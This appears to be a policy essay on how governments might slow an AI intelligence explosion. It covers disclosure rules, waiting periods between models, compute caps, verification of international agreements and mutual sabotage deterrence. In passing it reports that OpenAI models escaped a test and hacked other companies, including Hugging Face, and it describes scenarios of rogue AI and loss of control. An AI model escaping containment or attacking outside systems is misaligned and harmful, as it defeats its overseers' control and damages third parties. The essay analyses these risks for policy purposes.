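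The American government has also shown that it is willing to confront a frontier company. Anthropic asked for assurances that the military wouldn't use Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused to accept any restrictions, and the Pentagon designated the company a supply-chain risk, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (2026). An appeals court upheld the designation by two votes to one in September. The majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its own models was a security risk, according to *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer. In August, a federal court in California had found that a parallel designation under a different law was unconstitutional retaliation for the company's speech.

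This is good evidence that the state is not too dependent on AI companies to punish one, but much weaker evidence that it would stop an intelligence explosion. The Pentagon wanted fewer limits on how it could use Claude. It made no decision about AI that improves AI, and its designation left Anthropic free to keep automating research.

An accident might force that decision. In AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?*, another fictional scenario, deaths caused by an AI system lead to protests, and Congress passes a long-debated bill. The bill makes companies hand over their models for national security tests and pays for safety research, but it doesn't stop them from automating their research. A real accident, the hacking of Hugging Face by OpenAI's models in 2026, attracted attention around the world, but the United States still had no new law by December.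 It killed nobody, so a deadly accident could have a much larger effect.

A government might also mistake its first serious loss of control over an AI for an attack by a rival, and respond by speeding up its own AI projects. In RAND's cyberattack scenario, before the players knew who was responsible, they disagreed about whether to blame China, terrorists or a rogue AI. They saw an attack by China as an act of war that called for a forceful response, but if a rogue AI was responsible, they wanted China's help at once to lock down computer networks. Smith and colleagues note that the players thought they couldn't do both.

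## Could governments slow or stop one if they chose to?

A government could probably delay an intelligence explosion at home by several months, perhaps a year, by regulating a handful of companies. A longer delay would need an agreement with rival states, and the technology for verifying limits on the pace of AI development inside foreign data centres barely exists. A government could also threaten to sabotage a rival's project, which requires no agreement but might start a war.

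### Seeing inside the companies

Officials can't slow automated research they don't know about. Chan and colleagues therefore want governments to consider requiring regular reports on how much research AI does and how quickly algorithms are becoming more efficient. Companies would also report how they divide research spending among staff, compute for experiments and compute for running AI systems that do research. Economists need those figures to improve their estimates of r, the returns to research effort. Other reports would cover safety, including how a company decides to hand more research to AI systems and what has gone wrong when it has done so.

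In August 2026 the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, proposed narrower disclosure requirements. Congress would require companies to disclose only how they manage the risks, what incidents they have had and how they intend their models to behave. The institute wants companies to publish most of the technical information voluntarily. But voluntary publication is least reliable when it matters most, because a company whose AI had begun to improve very quickly would have commercial reasons to keep quiet.

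Current law leaves large gaps. According to IFP, neither California's SB 53 nor New York's similar RAISE Act would have required OpenAI to disclose that its models had escaped a test and hacked other companies. The FRONTIER Act, a bill introduced in Congress in July 2026, would make companies report such incidents within 72 hours.

Reports also depend on the honesty of whoever writes them. American nuclear plants have resident inspectors from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, and Chan and colleagues suggest something similar for certain AI companies. Outsiders could audit or supervise the research from inside, or test each new model before the company uses it internally. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, says Anthropic has begun working with embedded evaluators who have similar access to employees'. IFP proposes sending staff from the government's Center for AI Standards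 and Innovation into the companies and giving the centre at least $84 million a year.

A company can end a voluntary arrangement or limit what evaluators publish, as Anthropic did when it redacted much of METR's evidence. A legal right of access would solve that problem, but inspectors would also need to know what should alarm them.

*Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (Clymer, Duan and colleagues, 2025) proposes an unusually concrete threshold for when AI has automated most of a company's research. A company reaches it once losing its AI agents would hurt productivity more than laying off half of its engineers and researchers. The group behind the paper includes researchers from Tsinghua and Fudan universities in China and from Western organisations.

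Anthropic may already have reached that point. In March 2026, its median researcher reported being four times as productive with AI. If that figure is right for its researchers overall, losing AI would cut their output by three-quarters, while laying off half of them would presumably cut it by about half. Anthropic thinks the fourfold figure is too high, but losing AI would reduce output more than the layoffs would as long as the true figure is above two.

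Clymer and colleagues' second threshold is AI that could improve itself to a catastrophic level within about a year, with little human help and less than a hundred times the compute of today's largest training runs. They think that by then governments might need new legal powers to intervene quickly. They describe both thresholds as aids to discussion, not triggers for action, so a legislature would still have to decide what happens when a company's AI crosses one.

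### Waiting before a new model builds the next one

Amodei wants the law to make companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to develop its successor. Anthropic has voluntarily adopted a 14-day wait, which could grow over time, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026). The wait applies only to using the new model for research on making future models more capable, and older models can continue that research.

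Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, finds a 14-day wait for each generation of Claude so inadequate that it nearly leaves him speechless. Even if six more generations followed the start of recursive self-improvement, which he considers an optimistic assumption, the waits would total only 84 days.

Longer waits would slow an explosion considerably more. In the calculation by Chan and colleagues, software efficiency doubles nine times in the first 17 months after full automation. The table extends that calculation to different waits, assuming that each doubling produces a new model and that the company uses its newest permitted model for research until the wait is over.

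| Wait for each new model | Time for nine doublings | Length of the ninth doubling |
|---|---|---|
| None | 17 months | 15 days |
| 14 days | 19 months | 24 days |
| 60 days | 27 months | 45 days |
| 90 days | 31 months | 55 days |

A doubling takes about 137 days at today's pace. With a 90-day wait, progress during the ninth doubling would be about two and a half times as fast as today, instead of nine times. A fixed wait has little effect while each doubling takes four months, but a large one once a doubling would otherwise take two weeks. These figures are only illustrative, and they depend on r, which is uncertain.

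A company could try to avoid the wait by improving a model in small steps and never calling the result new. California's SB 27, which Senator Josh Becker introduced on 8 December 2026, addresses this by restarting the wait whenever the company changes the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts. During the wait, the company could still sell the model, test it or use it for security.

### Limiting compute for research

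SB 27 would also cap the share of a very large developer's compute that can go to frontier research, including training, experiments and running AI agents. A cap slows research from the first day, while a wait has its main effect later, so the two rules work well together. If research slowed in proportion, halving a company's research compute would mean nine doublings took 34 months instead of 17. Each doubling would still take about a quarter less time than the last, so the cap would delay the acceleration but not prevent it.

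The bill doesn't yet specify the share or the length of the wait. Because the cap would be a share of a company's compute, a company that doubled its total compute could also double its research compute.

Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing SB 27*, support the bill and think that it might buy "quite optimistically, a year or so". They belong to the AI Futures Project and have advised one of the bill's sponsors. Even so, they list serious weaknesses:

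- The rules cover only models trained with more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. Algorithms are improving so quickly that a new model below that limit can probably beat an older, larger one, so a company could do its research with small models.
- A startup could do research with a frontier company's newest model, without any wait, and the results might find their way back.
- Each developer chooses how to measure its own compute, and independent checks of the figures would begin only in October 2028, 18 months after the cap.

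A legislature could fix most of these problems by removing the size limit and starting the audits earlier. But the rules would then cover more companies and require more inspectors, so they would cost more and be harder to pass.

### What the rules would cost, and who might abuse them

Slower AI research would delay some cures and economic growth, but the delay would do less harm if companies put the freed compute to other uses. Under IFP's definition of pacing, if a company's automated research crossed a danger threshold, the government would encourage it to move chips and staff into serving customers, building new applications, or making AI and society safer. IFP says AI might still improve much faster under such a policy than it does today. It doesn't think automation justifies these steps yet, but it wants officials to prepare them.

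IFP also warns that without a plan, a frightened public might demand something cruder, such as a ban on new data centres. That would hold back medical uses of AI along with the dangerous research.

Foreign competition is a harder problem. IFP estimates that Chinese and open-weight models are about eight months behind the leading American ones. If a rival with no waiting period started its own explosion eight months after the leader and progressed at the same speed, it would finish nine doublings after about 25 months. A leader with a 14-day wait would still be about six months ahead, but one with a 60-day wait would finish slightly after the rival, and one with a 90-day wait would be more than five months behind. China's shortage of advanced chips would probably give the leader more time than this. Rivals also learn from American models, so slowing those models may slow the rivals too.

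A government could also misuse the power to slow research. Chan and colleagues give the example of a badly designed rule that lets officials hold back every company except a favoured one. That company could then gain the lead that makes an explosion dangerous. The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic over military uses of Claude suggests how a government might be tempted to use such a power as leverage in an unrelated argument. Fixed rules, such as a 60-day wait for everyone, leave much less room for favouritism than case-by-case decisions, such as granting licences or blocking any training run that seems too risky.

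These rules might not bind the government itself. A president who restrained private companies could still let a government laboratory go ahead, unless the law covered government laboratories too.

### What inspectors could check abroad

Two governments that agreed to slow down would each want proof that the other was complying. As with the 1963 test ban, cheating would need to be hard to hide. That may be possible, because frontier AI needs huge numbers of chips in large buildings that use a lot of power. This is how the main things to check compare:

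| What to check | How | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Where the chips are | Sales and supply-chain records, chip tracking | Smuggled chips and chips sold before records began |
| Large data centres | Satellite images, heat sensors, spies | Can't show what the computers are doing |
| Type of work | Meters that record power use | Still experimental, and the owner may disguise the work |
| Declared training runs | Repeating a sample of the computation | Still experimental, and misses undeclared sites |
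| New algorithms | Spies, inspections of research records | Ideas leave little physical trace |

IFP describes four technologies that could make inspections more precise without exposing commercial or military secrets. The simplest is a meter attached to a data centre's existing equipment, which would record measurements such as power use so that inspectors could infer what kind of work was being done. A long training run would probably produce different readings from a service that answers customers' questions. Automated researchers may be harder to spot, because much of their work, like serving customers, consists of running a finished model.

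In a spot check, a computer repeats a small random sample of the other country's work and compares the results. If a company ran 100 forbidden jobs and inspectors repeated 1% of all jobs, they would have about a 63% chance of catching at least one. With 500 forbidden jobs, the chance would be over 99%. So sampling is good at catching large-scale cheating, the kind that matters most for an intelligence explosion, but it only works on jobs the company has declared.

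Chips could also contain secure mechanisms that confirm how their owners have used them. Nvidia already sells a basic version of this, but it would have to become much harder to defeat. The most ambitious idea is a trusted AI inspector that would read a country's secret records, report only whether anyone had broken the agreement, and then have its memory wiped. Both governments would have to trust the same AI system, which would be hard for countries that had signed the agreement because they didn't trust AI.

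None of these technologies is mature. IFP reports that by some optimistic counts barely 50 people worldwide work on technical verification, and that most of the promising ideas have no working prototype. It proposes a consortium of government and industry to develop the technologies, along with contests in which teams win prizes for cheating on mock agreements without getting caught. Such contests would be a good test, since a real cheater would have a state's resources.

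Governments that wanted a reliable agreement today would need cruder methods, such as large-scale inspections or shutting down data centres. A full halt at large sites would be easier to check than a limit on the pace of AI development, because an idle data centre gives off little heat and uses little power, while enforcing a limit requires inspectors to tell permitted work from forbidden work. IFP fears that without better tools for checking compliance, agreements meant to limit the pace of AI development could become agreements to pause it.

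### What they would miss

An agreement to limit large data centres would weaken over time. If training efficiency kept doubling every 4.5 months, then after three years training a model of a given ability would take about 1/250 as much compute. A site too small to matter when the governments signed the agreement might then be able to train a model like today's best. The governments would have to keep lowering the limit and inspecting more sites, or slow algorithmic research.

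Governments would find it hard to enforce limits on AI research, because researchers can test many ideas in small experiments on existing chips and spread that work across ordinary-looking sites. In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek surprised American policymakers with R1, a model that came close to the best American ones despite the company's relatively modest computing resources. Inspectors who had counted only chips and buildings would have missed much of what made R1 possible.

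Open-weight models also weaken an agreement, because nobody can recall the copies once a company publishes a model's weights. A government could stop its companies from training anything better, but people elsewhere could keep improving the published model and use it to automate research. How much this matters depends on how far open models are behind the leading models. Chan and colleagues cite an estimate of four months, half of IFP's figure. Anyone who downloads these models still needs a great many chips to run an automated workforce, so chip controls would remain useful even after controls on models had failed.

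Secret sites would be the most dangerous gap in verification. If a country had already hidden a large stock of chips, even perfect checks on its declared data centres would give false reassurance. Finding those chips is mainly a job for intelligence agencies, and it gets harder the longer the country has had to prepare. IFP wants American intelligence agencies to track foreign chips the way they track material for nuclear weapons.

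### Threatening to sabotage a rival

A state that can't get an agreement might use threats. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Center for AI Safety director Dan Hendrycks, former Google CEO Eric Schmidt and Scale AI founder Alexandr Wang argue that any major power would try to stop a rival from turning a lead in AI into permanent dominance. They expect states to threaten to sabotage any rival project that seems about to succeed, and they call the resulting stand-off mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM).

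MAIM's name recalls mutual assured destruction, but under MAIM a state threatens to attack a rival's AI project before it is finished, rather than to retaliate after being attacked. The state would begin with covert sabotage and could escalate to open cyberattacks, physical attacks on data centres and finally wider hostilities. Escalating gradually gives the rival chances to back down. Hendrycks and colleagues also suggest building data centres away from cities, so that an attack would kill fewer civilians.

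They predict that states will be tempted to attack anyway, so they recommend clear signals, inspections and agreed steps, which they argue would be safer than improvising in a crisis. For the threat to work, a state must be able to see what its rival is doing and damage the project. The rival must also believe that the state would attack and know roughly what would provoke it. Critics have challenged each of these conditions.

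#### Can a state see the project?

Jason Ross Arnold argues in AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) that governments often couldn't slow or stop an intelligence explosion. A state might miss a rival's breakthrough in algorithms and act too late. Or it might see a rival stockpiling chips for an ordinary national cloud service, mistake this for a bid for superintelligence, and attack. Spying could make things worse, because information about a rival's progress could also help the spying country catch up.

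Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, reply that poor visibility is a danger in any race to superintelligence, not a flaw specific to MAIM. That's true, but a policy of attacking at the right moment still depends on knowing when that moment has come. They also expect the threat of sabotage to push states into accepting inspections. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Refining MAIM* (2025) argues that this is circular, because a state needs inspections to know when to carry out its threat but has to make a believable threat to get them. A state could avoid this problem by threatening something else its rival values, but that would be closer to blackmail than to defence.

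#### Can it do enough damage?

For now, frontier AI is an easy target. Hendrycks and Khoja point out that it depends on enormous, hot data centres that are hard to bury, on companies with weak security, and on a supply chain that a powerful state could block for months or years.

MIRI accepts that sabotage could slow an AI project but doubts it could stop one. A developer whose training run was corrupted could restart from a saved copy. Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iran's nuclear programme, probably affected only about 11% of the centrifuges it could have reached. In the tabletop games MIRI describes, the United States and China often sabotage each other's projects, and both keep progressing, but more slowly.

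Targets may also get harder to hit. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum warn that if companies learn to keep out hackers and saboteurs, a state could threaten them only with missiles. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that protecting a project against attack takes money and time away from research, and that a rival who does it while refusing inspections reveals its intentions. This is a fair point about a sudden effort to build bunkers. But every responsible company should want better security against hackers, because it also protects against theft, so such security would be weak evidence of a government's plans.

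#### Would anyone believe the threat?

Sabotaging a nuclear power is much riskier than sabotaging Iran, the comparison Hendrycks and Khoja use. A covert cyberattack might be worth that risk, but a missile strike on a data centre in Virginia or Inner Mongolia could start a war. A rival might reasonably guess that its opponent would stop short of a strike.

Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr raise a more basic problem in their commentary for the research organisation RAND, *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage* (2025). A state loses its project whether it gives the project up or has it sabotaged. The threat of sabotage therefore adds little reason to stop, and a government might as well carry on and hope that the attack fails. MIRI concludes that MAIM would have to threaten wider punishment to be effective, which would make it far more dangerous.

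Hendrycks and Khoja give a partial answer. If a state's rival attacks only projects that let AI run AI research, the state can still develop AI more slowly without being attacked, so it doesn't have to choose between superintelligence and no AI at all. It then has something to lose by going further. This seems right to me, but it depends on both sides knowing which projects would be attacked.

#### Where is the limit?

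Hendrycks and Khoja suggest setting the limit at fully autonomous AI research, such as a huge fleet of AI systems designing the next generation without people. MIRI objects that companies automate research gradually, so a rival could approach the limit in steps too small to justify an attack. In August 2026, Claude already led about a quarter of Anthropic's research, though none of it was fully autonomous. A company could automate much more and stay under the limit by having a person approve each step, as it could under a ban on self-improvement.

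The limit also comes very late. Critics such as David Abecassis think the last stage might take only days or weeks, leaving no time to respond. Hendrycks and Khoja say most projections put it at months to years. Chan and colleagues' calculation of 17 months supports them, but a foreign government might not notice for much of that time.

Hendrycks and Khoja add that deterrence doesn't need an exact limit. The United States has never said precisely which cyberattack on its power grid would bring a nuclear response, and nobody has tested that limit. The ambiguity works partly because a rival gains little by approaching the limit. But with AI, every step towards the limit makes a country's companies more productive, so a rival always has a reason to find out how far it can go.

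*Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, by Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney, also makes the weaker objections that a state might be unable to tell who had sabotaged it and that retaliation would be less reliable than with nuclear weapons. Hendrycks and Khoja respond convincingly that MAIM doesn't rely on retaliation, because sabotage damages a project whoever carries it out. A government could still cause trouble by blaming the wrong country, though.

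MIRI would put the limit much earlier, at the making of advanced chips or their concentration in large data centres. Breaches would be easier to detect, and there would be more time to respond. But such a limit would also stop a lot of useful AI, and a state would have to threaten war over something its rival considers ordinary business. MIRI's co-founder, Eliezer Yudkowsky, accepted these drawbacks in 2023, when he called for an international moratorium backed by a willingness to bomb data centres that break it.

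### Which of these could last?

Domestic rules to slow or stop an intelligence explosion could last for months, and perhaps for a year or two. Politics would limit how long they last as much as technology would, because each month of delay would make foreign competitors seem closer and strengthen companies' case for repeal. A government with a large advantage in chips could keep the rules longer, while one that believed its rival was about to overtake it might abandon them within weeks.

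Sabotage also seems likely to delay a project by months. Hendrycks and Khoja hope that deterrence could hold "for some years" until states can move to something more stable. That is possible if both governments are cautious and the early signals work. But the threat of sabotage has to work every time either country gets close to an intelligence explosion, and the other side would learn from each attack how to protect its next project.

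Of these routes, only an agreement between the leading powers has a good chance of lasting for years, because it would remove the pressure to catch up. It would still need regular revision as algorithms improved, and it might fail within a few years if neither side could find hidden chips. It is also the furthest from ready. A crude halt at the largest data centres could begin as soon as both governments wanted one, but a speed limit that let ordinary AI work continue would first need better inspection tools.

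Domestic rules could provide some of that time. A 90-day wait between models would stretch the 17 months in the example above to about 31. Clymer and colleagues estimate that most of the safety practices they recommend take more than two years to prepare, and there is little reason to expect verification to take less time when so few people are working on it. To keep the option of a longer delay, a government would therefore have to start funding that work well before it knew whether an explosion was coming.
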